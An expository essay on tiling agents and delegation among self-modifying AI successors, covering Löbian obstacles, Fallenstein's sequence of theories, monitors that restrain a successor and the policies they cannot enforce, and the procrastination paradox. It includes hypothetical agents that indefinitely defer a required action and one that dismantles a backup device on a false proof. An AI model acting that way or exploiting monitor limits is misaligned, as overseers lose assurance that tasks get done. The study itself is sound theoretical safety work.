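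$$\mathrm{Con}(T) \to (\Box_T\varphi \to \varphi).$$

An agent whose theory contains PA and proves $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ therefore has reflection for all Π1 sentences of $T$. The converse also holds, because 0 = 1 is a Π1 sentence and reflection for it is equivalent to $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. So for safety goals, trusting the successor's proofs is equivalent to believing that its theory is consistent.

A successor usually proves a statement about an action, of the form "if I take action $b$, the goal $G$ is achieved". If $G$ is a Π1 sentence, so is this statement, as long as a program can check whether the successor takes $b$. For example, "if I take action $b$, the vault is always shut" is equivalent to "for every day $n$, if I take action $b$, the vault is shut on day $n$".

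### An endless sequence of theories

Each agent in the chain needs a theory that proves its successor's theory consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they cannot all use the same theory. The first agent can start with a theory that has several layers of reflection on top of ZFC and let each successor use one layer fewer, but Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent with seven layers can justify only seven rewrites this way. An endless chain needs an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent.

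Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found such a sequence, which Fallenstein wrote up in a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Let $\psi(n)$ be the sentence "the number $n$ does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction". The theories are

$$T_n = \mathrm{PA} + \big(\psi(n) \to \mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\big), \qquad n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

So $T_n$ consists of PA and the axiom that if $n$ does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then $T_{n+1}$ is consistent. Although each theory refers to the next, a single program can define the whole sequence by listing the axioms of $T_n$ for any given $n$ and referring to its own text where it has to mention $T_{n+1}$. This does not show that the theories are consistent, since a theory that includes reflection for itself can be defined in the same way and is inconsistent.

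If ZFC is consistent, each theory proves the next one consistent. This is because no number encodes a ZFC proof of a contradiction, and PA can confirm this for any particular number by decoding and checking it. For example, PA proves $\psi(7)$, which together with the extra axiom of $T_7$ yields $\mathrm{Con}(T_8)$. But PA cannot prove that the check succeeds for every number, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent.

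The proof that the theories are consistent is more surprising, because it begins by supposing that ZFC is not. We carry out this first part inside ZFC. If ZFC is inconsistent, some number encodes a ZFC proof of a contradiction. Let $m$ be the smallest such number. Then $\psi(m)$ is false and PA can prove that it is false, so the extra axiom of $T_m$ adds nothing, and $T_m$ has the same theorems as PA. For the number before it, $\psi(m-1)$ is true, so $T_{m-1}$ is equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent". Likewise, $T_{m-2}$ is equivalent to PA plus the consistency of $T_{m-1}$, and so on back to $T_0$. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then $T_0$ is consistent, or equivalently

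$$\neg\mathrm{Con}(T_0) \to \mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{ZFC}).$$

Now suppose, reasoning outside ZFC, that $T_0$ is inconsistent. Then there is a finite $T_0$ proof of a contradiction, which can be checked in ZFC, so ZFC proves $\neg\mathrm{Con}(T_0)$. By the implication above, ZFC also proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, so is $T_0$.

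The other theories are then consistent too. If $T_1$ were inconsistent, $T_0$ would prove this, since a contradiction in $T_1$ can be verified in $T_0$. But $T_0$ also proves that $T_1$ is consistent, so $T_0$ would be inconsistent, which we have ruled out. The same argument leads from $T_1$ to $T_2$, and so on.

Soundness then follows easily. The only axiom that $T_n$ adds to PA is that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent if $\psi(n)$ holds. Since $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, this axiom is true, and so are all the theorems of $T_n$. In an earlier sequence by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, each theory proves a stronger claim, the full soundness of the next theory, and Fallenstein notes that those theories are consistent but unsound.

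We can avoid relying on set theory by replacing "a ZFC proof" in the definition of $\psi(n)$ with "a $T_0$ proof". Fallenstein shows that the theories are then consistent if we accept a more modest series: PA, PA plus the consistency of PA, that theory plus its own consistency, and so on.

### How a chain of agents can use the sequence

Suppose the first agent uses $T_0$, its successor uses $T_1$, and so on, and they all have Fallenstein's example goal, "do not destroy the world". In a computable world, only a bounded amount of computation can happen before time $t$, so a program can check whether the world still exists at time $t$. The goal requires this check to succeed for every $t$, so it is a Π1 sentence.

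Before deciding whether to build the successor, the first agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will take an action only if it finds a $T_1$ proof that the action never leads to the destruction of the world. Otherwise the successor does nothing, and we assume that the first agent can prove this is harmless. The first agent's theory proves that $T_1$ is consistent, so it also proves that any Π1 sentence provable in $T_1$ is true. The first agent concludes that the successor's actions will never destroy the world, without having to predict what they will be. The successor can later reason in the same way about an agent that uses $T_2$.

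Here the index goes up with each handover, so it never runs out. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that agents can justify an indefinite sequence of rewrites in this way. They extend the method to a goal of maximising discounted reward, which they express in Π1 form.

Each successor's theory is strictly weaker than its predecessor's. $T_n$ proves everything that $T_{n+1}$ proves, because the extra axiom of $T_{n+1}$ is a Π1 sentence and $T_n$ proves that every Π1 theorem of $T_{n+1}$ is true. $T_n$ also proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, which $T_{n+1}$ cannot prove about itself.

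The loss is probably small. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by its *proof-theoretic ordinal*. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite, and no sequence of them can decrease forever. The ordinals of the theories $T_n$ never increase, so they must all be the same from some point on, and by this measure the successors do not keep getting less capable. Fallenstein conjectures that the ordinals are the same from the start and equal to the ordinal of PA, but says he had not had time to check.

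Even an agent with only safety goals cannot keep the same theory, because Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving reflection for its own Π1 sentences. An agent that uses $T_5$ can accept a successor that uses $T_6$ or $T_9$, but not one that uses $T_5$ or $T_4$. Leaving its code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so the agent cannot justify staying as it is and has to give up some of its theory at every step.

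### Accepting a copy of oneself

An agent that wants to keep its axioms could instead change what it requires of a successor. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post by cousin_it, contains a toy problem for testing such ideas. A *tiling* agent can approve successors that share its design, so that the design repeats like a tile. In the toy problem, someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program's source code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. A program wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those successors accept, and so on.

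Accepting chocolate is a safety goal, even though it sounds like a task to complete. A program loses only if some finite chain of acceptances ends with a program that turns the chocolate down, and nothing that happens later can undo the loss.

Some winning programs are easy to write. One accepts chocolate and rejects every successor, which is too restrictive. Another accepts only exact copies of itself, so it would reject a successor whose code differed only by a comment. A third accepts a successor if PA proves that the successor wins. This program wins, but it rejects its own copy because PA cannot prove that this kind of program wins.

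Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that the agent should prove that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of trying to prove safety directly. The post starts with the definition that fails. Call a program $X$ *good* if, for every finite sequence of programs that begins with $X$ and in which each program accepts the next, all of them accept the chocolate. Let Bot be a program that accepts the chocolate, and that accepts $Y$ as its successor exactly when its theory $T$ proves $\mathrm{good}(Y)$. To accept itself, Bot needs a proof that Bot is good, which requires

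$$\forall Y:\ \Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y) \to \mathrm{good}(Y).$$

Now let $Y$ be a program that refuses chocolate. $T$ can prove that $Y$ is not good, so if $T$ also proved the implication above, it would prove that $T$ does not prove $\mathrm{good}(Y)$. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so $T$ would also prove its own consistency. As before, this is possible only if $T$ is inconsistent.

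The repaired definition asks for less. Call $X$ *good\** if $X$ accepts the chocolate and, for every successor $Y$ that $X$ accepts, $T$ proves that $Y$ is good\*. The definition refers to itself, but only within a statement about what $T$ proves, and logicians have a standard construction for sentences of that kind. Let Bot\* accept the chocolate and accept $Y$ exactly when $T$ proves $\mathrm{good}^*(Y)$. For Bot\* to be good\*, the following must hold:

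$$\forall Y:\ \Box\,\mathrm{good}^*(Y) \to \Box\,\mathrm{good}^*(Y).$$

Both sides are the same, so $T$ proves this immediately, and Bot\* accepts itself.

Payor also shows that Bot\* accepts Bot and every successor that Bot accepts. A commenter worried that this self-referential definition might have many solutions, in which case agents built on different ones would not trust each other. The commenter then withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent.

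The repair does not show that $T$ can be trusted. When Bot\* accepts $Y$, it has established that a proof exists that $Y$ is good\*, but it acts without inferring that $Y$ is good\*, which it still cannot do. Weaver's machine did the same when it acted on "$A$ is provable" without having established $A$. To guarantee that no program in the chain ever refuses the chocolate, someone outside has to assume that $T$ is sound. If $T$ is sound, the proof about the first successor is correct, so that successor is good\*. There is then a correct proof that the next successor is good\*, and so on down the chain.

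It is not enough here for $T$ to be consistent. Suppose that $T$ is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Then $T$ proves that $T$ is inconsistent, and hence that $T$ proves every sentence, including $\mathrm{good}^*(Y)$ for every $Y$. So $T$ proves that any program that accepts the chocolate is good\*, whatever successors it accepts. Bot\* would therefore accept a program that takes the chocolate and accepts every successor, and the next program in the chain could refuse the chocolate. The original Bot would not make this mistake with the same theory, because $T$ can prove that such a program is not good and, being consistent, does not also prove that it is good. This example is an inference from the two definitions and does not appear in Payor's post. It suggests that the repair achieves self-acceptance by relying on a stronger assumption about $T$.

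Bot\* also rejects some successors that seem harmless. One is a program that accepts $Y$ when it finds a proof that a proof of $\mathrm{good}^*(Y)$ exists. To approve this program, Bot\* would have to infer "a proof exists" from "there is a proof that a proof exists", which requires the trust in $T$ that it lacks. Payor calls the approach brittle and specific to this problem, and credits the idea to another writer's post from 13 years earlier.

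Cousin_it's own solution in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* is closer to the invariance argument. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. The program $X$ accepts chocolate, and it accepts $Y$ if PA proves that $Y$ cannot lose in fewer steps than $X$. It accepts itself, because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. $X$ cannot lose in one step, because it accepts chocolate. If PA is sound, no successor that $X$ accepts can lose in one step either. So $X$ cannot lose in two steps, and then neither can its successors. The same argument applies to every number of steps, so $X$ wins.

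A slightly different rule fails badly, which shows that a safety goal does not protect an agent from a badly chosen rule of trust. Suppose that $X$ accepts $Y$ if PA proves "if $X$ is a winner, then $Y$ is a winner". $X$ would then accept every loser, even though the rule appears to pass the invariant on. For example, let $Y$ be a program that refuses chocolate. If PA proves the implication, then $X$ accepts $Y$, so $X$ is not a winner, and the implication is true because its first half is false. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the implication is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the implication itself, and $X$ accepts $Y$.

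### Restraining a successor instead of trusting it

An agent that cannot prove its successor harmless may still be able to restrain it, for example with a monitor that switches the successor off just before it opens the vault. The monitor does not have to predict what the successor will do in the long run.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, determined what such monitors can achieve. His monitors see each step that a running program is about to take and can stop the program, but they have no information about its future steps or about other runs that it might have had. He shows that every policy they can enforce is a safety property. The proof rests on three observations:

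- The monitor sees one run at a time, so the policy must judge each run by itself.
- If the monitor rejects the beginning of a run, the policy must reject every continuation too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that a good continuation will make up for it.
- If the policy rejects a run, the monitor must reject it after finitely many steps.

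Together, these conditions define a safety property. In the button example, there is never a right moment for the monitor to step in, and switching off the successor would not get the button pressed.

Not every safety property is enforceable, however. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against making anyone wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since a wait that is too long cannot be undone. But the monitor can only stop the program, and time keeps passing after it does. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count. Similarly, if the vault door has a spring that pulls it open unless someone holds it shut, switching off the guardian causes the violation that the monitor was supposed to prevent.

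A monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert its own, as well as stop the program, can enforce more policies than a monitor that can only stop it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study such monitors in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. The monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then release them if the series turns out to be acceptable. It can enforce every safety property that permits the empty run and that a program can check on finite runs. It can also enforce some liveness properties, such as the policy that any nonempty run must eventually include an audit.

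The audit policy exempts runs in which nothing happens, so this example doesn't show that a monitor can make a successor deliver on an "eventually". The monitor holds everything back until the program performs the audit. If the program never does, the run looks empty from outside, and the policy permits an empty run. Without the exemption, the policy would require every run to include the audit, and that requirement has the same form as the button goal. Ligatti and colleagues state that their monitors cannot enforce it, because the empty run violates it. Their monitors act only in response to the program's actions, so an inactive program never triggers them.

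The technique also works only if the monitor can hold actions back. If a program sends an email and its next action depends on the reply, the monitor cannot hold the email back and let the program continue, because no reply would come. The monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have. With some liveness goals, the monitor may never reach a point where it can release the actions it has held. Suppose that a program must eventually close every file it opens, and that it always opens another file before it closes the previous one. Every file eventually gets closed, but at least one is always open after the start, so a monitor that waits until no file is open will wait forever.

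### The agent that does nothing

Safety goals are easy to enforce and to pass on partly because they never require anyone to act. Schneider notes that ruling out more runs never violates a safety property, so a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one. In the extreme case, the stricter policy permits no runs at all. In a chain of agents, each guardian could add a precaution of its own to the rules it inherited, and every handover would preserve the prohibition. After enough handovers, the guardians might no longer be allowed to do anything except sit in front of the door. (The application to chains is an inference from Schneider's remark.)

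Inaction may be acceptable in the vault example, where the guardians only need to keep the door shut. It is less acceptable when the goal is "do not destroy the world", because an agent can satisfy that by switching itself off on the first day. The chocolate problem has the same weakness, because a program can win by refusing all successors.

In Schneider's example from commerce, a policy requires that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it. But a seller that takes the money and then shuts down has not broken the rule. The customer would presumably prefer a policy under which payment guarantees service. That policy is not a safety property, because the seller could still deliver no matter how long the customer has waited.

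## Why can every agent promise “eventually” and none deliver?

An agent that leaves the button to its successor in effect promises that it or a later agent will press it. If nobody ever does, all of these promises are false, but there is no day on which anyone can show that one has been broken. This can happen even if the agents are neither lazy nor dishonest, because they can all follow a sensible rule and justify each day's wait with an argument that looks valid.

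### The argument step by step

Number the days from 0, and let agent $n$ be in charge on day $n$. Each agent follows the rule "press the button, unless you have a proof that a later agent will press it". On day 0, the agent in charge reasons as follows:

1. Agent 1 follows the same rule, so it will either press or have a proof that an agent after it presses.
2. If agent 1 has such a proof, the conclusion of the proof is true.
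3. Either way, some agent after agent 0 presses.
4. Agent 0 now has a proof that a later agent presses, so the rule lets it wait.

Agent 0 can confirm line 1 by reading agent 1's code. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 4 only applies the rule. The faulty step is line 2, reflection for agent 1's theory, which is false here. Agent 1 gets its proof by using the same four lines about agent 2, and every later agent does the same about its successor. Since they all wait, what they have proved is false.

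Agent 0 has no obvious reason to doubt line 2, since agent 1's proof is as good as its own. But agent 1's proof also has a line 2, which relies on agent 2's proof, and so on. Each agent shows only that its promise is good if the next agent's is, so no promise is ever shown to be good unconditionally.

Mathematical induction also links each case to its neighbour, but it starts from a base case that is proved separately. Suppose that agent 100 ignores the rule and always presses. Then agent 99's promise holds, so agent 98's does too, and so on back to agent 0. If agent 100 follows the rule like everyone else, the links remain but there is no base case. The links run from later days to earlier ones, so a base case would have to come from a later day, and every later agent also passes the job on.

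This cannot be the whole explanation, because the vault's guardians rely on each other in much the same way. The vault stays shut from tomorrow on if tomorrow's guardian keeps it shut that day and later guardians keep it shut from the day after on. There is no last guardian either, yet the vault stays shut.

### One equation with two solutions

Let $X$ be a set of histories, and say that $X$ holds on a given day if the history from that day on belongs to $X$. The links between the agents' promises then amount to an equation:

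$$X \text{ holds now} \iff \text{someone presses now, or } X \text{ holds at the next step}.$$

The goal "someone presses now or later" satisfies this equation, and so does the set of all histories. If $X$ contains every history, then $X$ holds on every day, so both sides of the equation are true whether or not anyone ever presses.

If each day contains either a press or a wait and nothing else, there are no other solutions. If a history has a press on day 40, the equation makes $X$ hold on day 40, therefore also on day 39, and so on back to day 0. Every solution therefore contains every history with a press. For the history in which nobody presses, the equation requires only that $X$ holds today exactly if it holds tomorrow, so a solution can include that history or leave it out.

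For the vault, the equation has "and" in place of "or":

$$Y \text{ holds now} \iff \text{the vault is shut now, and } Y \text{ holds at the next step}.$$

If the vault is open on day 12, $Y$ fails that day, so it also fails on day 11, and so on back to day 0. No solution contains such a history. The equation again leaves one history undecided, the one in which the vault is always shut.

| Equation | Smallest solution | Largest solution |
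|---|---|---|
| Pressed now, or $X$ next | Someone eventually presses | Every history, including the one in which nobody presses |
| Shut now, and $Y$ next | No history at all | The vault is always shut |

Mutual trust shows only that the future belongs to the largest solution. The agents assume that every promise is good, check that each promise follows from the next, and find no conflict. This check rules out a history only if something goes wrong on an identifiable day. It rules out every bad history for the vault, so the largest solution there is the safety goal itself. For the button, it rules out nothing. The largest solution then contains every history, including those in which the button is never pressed, so an agent learns nothing about the button by showing that the future belongs to it.

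The invariance argument for the vault is a check of this kind. A similar argument for the button proves only a condition that also holds if every agent waits.

To get from the largest solution to the smallest, an agent has to show that the press is only finitely many steps away, for instance with a countdown. The two equations are standard in temporal logic, but applying them to chains of agents is an inference.

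### A version with a limited search

No program can follow the rule exactly as stated. An agent that hasn't found a proof can always search longer, so it might search forever without pressing or deciding to wait. Limiting the search fixes this and makes the paradox precise enough to derive.

Let agent $n$ use a theory $T_n$ that contains PA, and let one program list the axioms of all these theories. Let $P(n)$ mean "agent $n$ presses" and $E(n)$ mean "some agent $m \ge n$ presses". Agent $n$ checks every proof in $T_n$ of length at most $f(n)$, where $f$ is a computable function. If one of them proves $E(n+1)$, the agent waits, and otherwise it presses.

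All the agents can run the same program with a different number as input, so the program can refer to later agents by referring to its own text. Anyone can check $P(n)$ by running agent $n$, which makes $E(n)$ a Σ1 sentence. We make two assumptions about what each $T_n$ proves:

- Σ1 reflection for $T_{n+1}$, the principle that every Σ1 sentence provable in $T_{n+1}$ is true;
- that $f$ is total, which means that the computation of $f(m)$ stops for every number $m$.

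Now reason inside $T_n$. Since $f$ is total, agent $n+1$ finishes its search. It then either presses or has found a $T_{n+1}$ proof that an agent after it presses:

$$P(n+1)\ \lor\ \Box_{T_{n+1}}E(n+2).$$

If agent $n+1$ presses, then $E(n+1)$ is true. If it has found the proof, Σ1 reflection gives $E(n+2)$, which means that agent $n+2$ or a later one presses, so $E(n+1)$ is true in this case too. So $T_n$ proves $E(n+1)$. This works for every $n$, so every theory in the sequence proves that a later agent will press.

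Suppose these proofs always fit within the limit $f(n)$. Then every agent finds its proof and waits. Nobody ever presses, so $E(n+1)$ is false for every $n$, and every $T_n$ has proved a false Σ1 sentence. The reflection principle that each theory proves for the next is also false, because the next theory proves something false.

The proofs are easy to fit within the length that $f(n)$ allows. They have the same few steps for every $n$, and assuming that $f$ is total helps keep them short. Without this assumption, a proof in $T_n$ might have to include the computation of $f(n+1)$ line by line, which could make it too long.

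For a concrete case, we can change Fallenstein's sequence from the vault so that it has reflection in place of consistency:

$$T_n = \mathrm{PA} + \big(\psi(n) \to \text{Σ1 reflection for } T_{n+1}\big).$$

Here $\psi(n)$ again means that $n$ does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction. The earlier consistency argument carries over, so these theories are consistent if ZFC is. To use its extra axiom, $T_n$ has to check $\psi(n)$. The check gets longer as $n$ grows, but at a predictable rate, so a limit such as $f(n) = 2^{n+c}$ with a suitable constant $c$ leaves enough room. These agents use consistent theories and finish every search, and none of them ever presses. (This example is an inference from the earlier construction.)

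A tighter limit can get the button pressed. With a limit of zero, every agent presses at once because it has no time to find a proof that would let it wait. An agent whose proof does not fit within the limit will also press, but only because its search ended before it reached an argument it would have accepted. If all the $T_n$ were sound for Σ1 sentences, every $E(n+1)$ would be true, so agents would have to press for this reason infinitely often.

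Limits on computation do not generally exempt an agent from self-reference. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) introduces a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed, and applies it to agents that write proofs about themselves and each other.

### A press on a day that never comes

A consistent theory can be wrong about something this simple. In the example, $T_0$ proves that somebody presses. For any particular day, it also proves that nobody presses on that day, because it can reproduce the run of the agent in charge. But a proof can use only finitely many of these facts, and any finite list of days without a press is compatible with a press on a later day, so $T_0$ never reaches a contradiction.

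In his 2013 note on the paradox, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that covers the general case. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves that the next one is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" that can't be reached by counting up from 0. A theory with only nonstandard models is false of the ordinary numbers, even if it is consistent.

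The usual proof that nonstandard models exist resembles the button problem. ProofWiki's *Existence of Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic* adds to PA a symbol $x$ and an endless list of axioms: $x$ is not 0, $x$ is not 1, $x$ is not 2, and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy any finite part of this list if we choose $x$ large enough. By the compactness theorem, a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it has one, so the whole list has a model. In that model, $x$ is one of the extra numbers.

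In every model of the example's $T_0$, somebody presses the button, but on a day $x$ that comes after day 0, day 1, day 2 and every other day the chain will ever reach.

The button example also gives a short proof of the theorem if we remove the limit on the search, so that agent $n$ presses exactly if $T_n has no proof of $E(n+1)$. As before, each $T_n$ proves $E(n+1)$, because it proves that agent $n+1$ either presses or has a proof, in a sound theory, that a later agent presses. So no agent presses, and every $E(n+1)$ is false. Each $T_n$ therefore proves a false statement, so it cannot have the ordinary numbers as a model.

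Unlike the bounded version, this version needs no condition on the length of proofs, but its agents can't be run as programs, because they would have to know that no proof exists. The sentence $E(n+1)$ is also no longer Σ1, so the argument needs more than Σ1 reflection and assumes more trust between agents than the bounded version does.

The proof also requires that the series of theories can be described in arithmetic, so that arithmetical sentences can refer to all the later agents. This requirement is met whenever a program can list the series, which is the case for any chain somebody could build.

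The theorem explains why each theory in the sequence Fallenstein describes proves only that the next one is consistent. A series of sound theories that a program can list, with each theory proving the next one sound, would be ideal for delegation, but no such series exists.

### Components that rely on each other

Computer scientists found a similar failure when they tried to verify large systems one component at a time. A component usually works properly only if its surroundings, including the other components, do too. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, we show that one component guarantees a property $P_1$ if the other delivers $P_2$, and that the other guarantees $P_2$ if the first delivers $P_1$. We then conclude that the two together deliver both properties. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan’s Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, traces the idea to papers by Misra and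 Chandy in 1981 and Cliff Jones in 1983.

The conclusion looks circular, and whether it is valid depends on the properties. Abadi and Lamport (1995) show this in *Conjoining Specifications* with two processes. One controls a variable $c$ and keeps setting it to the current value of $d$, while the other controls $d$ and keeps setting it to the current value of $c$. Both variables start at 0.

Suppose the goal is for both variables always to equal 0. The first process guarantees this for $c$ if $d$ always equals 0, and the second guarantees it for $d$ if $c$ always equals 0. When they run together, neither variable ever changes, so the goal is met. Now suppose the goal is for both variables eventually to equal 1. The first process guarantees that $c$ eventually equals 1 if $d$ does, because it copies the 1 (provided that $d$ then stays at 1, as it does here once both variables agree). The second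 process makes the matching guarantee for $d$. But when the same two processes run together, both variables stay at 0 forever.

The "always" version is safe for any two processes that keep such guarantees, because the first to change its variable would break its guarantee before the other had changed its own. This argument doesn't work for "eventually", because neither process breaks its guarantee at a particular moment. Abadi and Lamport call these violations "sins of omission".

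The general principle is that "$M_1$ if $M_2$" and "$M_2$ if $M_1$" together imply "$M_1$ and $M_2$". This is invalid in ordinary logic because $M_1$ and $M_2$ could both be false. Abadi and Lamport's earlier paper, *Composing Specifications* (1993), proves that the principle nevertheless works, under some further conditions, if everything the components assume about their surroundings is a safety property. The properties that the components guarantee may include liveness.

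This suggests that a promise of "eventually" is not itself the problem for a chain of agents. An agent can promise that someone will press if it intends to press on its own day and relies on others only not to break the button first. It gets into trouble by relying on someone else's "eventually". (The application to agents is an inference from the theorem.)

Researchers who wanted to prove liveness from mutual reliance therefore had to add something. In *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (1982), Misra, Chandy and Smith prove safety properties of message-passing networks by induction on the number of messages, but they prove liveness with techniques similar to those for proving that a program stops. Abadi and Lamport mention two other rules that handle liveness. Amir Pnueli's needs an explicit induction step, and Eugene Stark's needs extra assertions that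 break the circular reasoning.

### Breaking the circle with time

Components of real systems depend on each other's liveness. *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) gives the example of a processor that executes instructions out of order. An instruction has to wait for its operands, the values it works on, which may be the results of other instructions. Sometimes an instruction in unit A waits for a result from unit B, and sometimes the reverse. To prove that every operand arrives, we have to assume that every result does, and vice versa.

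His solution is induction over time. When we prove that one property holds at time $t$, we may assume the other only up to time $t-1$. In the processor, the instruction that produces an operand always enters at least one time step before the instruction that needs it. To prove that operands arrive for an instruction that enters at time $t$, we therefore need to assume only that results arrive for instructions that entered by time $t-1$. If we follow the dependencies back, we eventually reach an instruction that waits for no other.

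Each circle of dependencies needs only one that goes back in time. McMillan also had to assume that the circuits allocating resources are fair. Under these conditions, a program checked the remaining cases in 3.2 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor, and the result holds for any number of registers and execution units.

Rushby gives a simpler version for two components. Let $P_2 \triangleright P_1$ mean that, at every time $t$, if $P_2$ has held at all times before $t$, then $P_1$ holds at $t$. If one component ensures $P_2 \triangleright P_1$ and the other ensures $P_1 \triangleright P_2$, then $P_1$ and $P_2$ always hold when the two run together. There are no times before time 0, so each component has to establish its own property then without help, which provides the base case that the circular argument lacked. Rushby proved the rule by a short induction over time and checked the proof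 by computer. The rule never leads to a false conclusion, but it cannot verify some correct systems.

It blocks the bad argument about the two copying processes, because the first process would have to ensure at time 0 that $c$ eventually equals 1 without assuming anything about $d$, which it cannot do.

The rule blocks the button argument in the same way. Agent 0 would have to show, without relying on any later agent's promise, that somebody presses the button. Each instruction in the processor waits only for the finitely many earlier ones, whereas each agent waits for later agents. Induction over time therefore shows what is wrong with the agents' argument, but correcting it would require the agents to behave differently.

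### Agents that do not use proofs

Few agents would decide whether to press a button by searching for theorems of arithmetic, but the problem is not limited to formal proof. The probabilistic system that Fallenstein and Soares mention has almost the same problem, even though an agent that works with probabilities might be expected to notice that nobody is likely to press. A version with *reflective oracles* makes the reason easier to see.

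An oracle here is an imaginary device that takes a program, which may toss coins, and a number $p$, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. A reflective oracle also answers correctly about programs that call that same oracle. To avoid contradictions, it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$.

Suppose each agent gets utility 1 if it or a later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. For each $i$, let $B_i$ be a program meant to compute whether agent $i$ or a later agent presses. It should output 1 if agent $i$ presses or $B_{i+1}$ outputs 1. Running $B_{i+1}$ directly would start an endless series of runs, so $B_i$ instead uses the oracle to draw that program's output with the right probability.

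Agent $i$ consults the oracle about $B_{i+1}$. If $B_{i+1}$ outputs 1 with probability less than 1, pressing is better than waiting, so the agent presses. If the probability is exactly 1, pressing and waiting look equally good, so the agent may do either.

Every $B_i$ outputs 1 with certainty. To see why, suppose some $B_i$ outputs 1 with probability less than 1. The same is then true of $B_{i+1}$, since $B_i$ is at least as likely to output 1 as $B_{i+1}$ is. Agent $i$ would therefore certainly press, and $B_i$ would certainly output 1, a contradiction. Since every $B_i$ outputs 1 with certainty, every agent is free to wait. The oracle's rules allow all of them to wait, even while every $B_i$ indicates that somebody presses.

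The oracle is right that each $B_i$ outputs 1, but that output doesn't establish that anyone presses the button. The programs satisfy the equation "pressed now, or $X$ next", whose largest solution makes $X$ true even if nobody presses. There are no axioms or proofs here, and Löb's theorem plays no part.

The result is weaker than the one for proofs in one respect, because agents that find their proofs must wait under their rule, whereas agents with an oracle are only allowed to. With some consistent oracles, they all press at their first opportunity, but nothing in the set-up favours those oracles over the others.

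### Chains that end

A different objection is that real chains are finite. Many decision procedures go wrong in infinite problems, so perhaps it does not matter much that this one does too.

The objection is right about chains with a known last agent. That agent has no successor, so it cannot prove that a later agent will press the button. It therefore presses the button itself, which fulfills all the earlier promises. But the agents' argument still works in a finite chain if no agent can tell which one is last.

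Suppose 1,000 agents use the theories from the bounded example, and then a flood destroys the machine. Each agent found its proof and waited, so none of them pressed the button, even though the chain was finite. Someone could fairly blame the agents' model of the world for leaving out the flood, but an agent that pressed the button on day 0 would not have needed to know about floods.

A finite stack of reflection layers sets an arbitrary limit on the number of rewrites, so designers also have a reason to consider chains without a fixed end. But if they remove the limit by letting every agent trust the next one completely, they also get the false theorem about the button.

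Some people find the infinite case worrying for a simpler reason. A person can see immediately that the button won't be pressed unless somebody presses it, however many days there are, so a formal system that doesn't account for this leaves out some ordinary reasoning. This argument won't persuade anyone who distrusts intuitions about infinity.

A more practical worry is that an agent can use the false theorem from the first day to make decisions that have nothing to do with waiting. Suppose a backup device next to the button would press it automatically after a year. Agent 0 has a proof that one of its successors will press the button, so it may conclude that the device is unnecessary and take it apart for the metal.

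## How much trust does each kind of goal require?

The agents at the button used consistent theories, but each theory proved the false statement that a later agent would press it. The vault's guardians could safely use the same theories because a consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Π1 sentence. An agent with the button goal therefore needs to know more than that its successor's theory is consistent. Logicians measure how much more on a scale called *n-consistency*.

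### The scale

A theory $T$ is $n$-consistent if adding a true $\Pi_n$ sentence as an axiom never produces a contradiction. A $\Pi_0$ sentence is a checkable condition with no "for every" or "for some" in front. PA already proves every true $\Pi_0$ sentence, so 0-consistency is ordinary consistency. A higher $n$ is a stronger requirement because the theory must be consistent with more true sentences.

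This definition concerns what we can add to a theory, whereas an agent wants to know which of its successor's theorems are true. The two questions have the same answer. For any theory $T$ with a modest amount of arithmetic, Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, list three equivalent conditions:

1. $T$ is $n$-consistent.
2. Every $\Sigma_n$ theorem of $T$ is true.
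3. Every $\Pi_{n+1}$ theorem of $T$ is true.

If $T$ proves a false $\Sigma_n$ sentence, its negation is a true $\Pi_n$ sentence that contradicts $T$. Conversely, if a true $\Pi_n$ sentence contradicts $T$, then $T$ proves its negation, which is a false $\Sigma_n$ sentence. So the first two conditions are equivalent. If $T$ proves a false sentence "for every $k$, $\sigma(k)$", where each $\sigma(k)$ is a $\Sigma_n$ sentence, then $\sigma(k)$ is false for some particular $k$, and $T$ proves that false $\Sigma_n$ sentence. The second condition therefore implies the third. The third implies the second because adding "for every" with an unused variable to the front of a $\Sigma_n$ sentence turns it into a $\Pi_{n+1}$ sentence.

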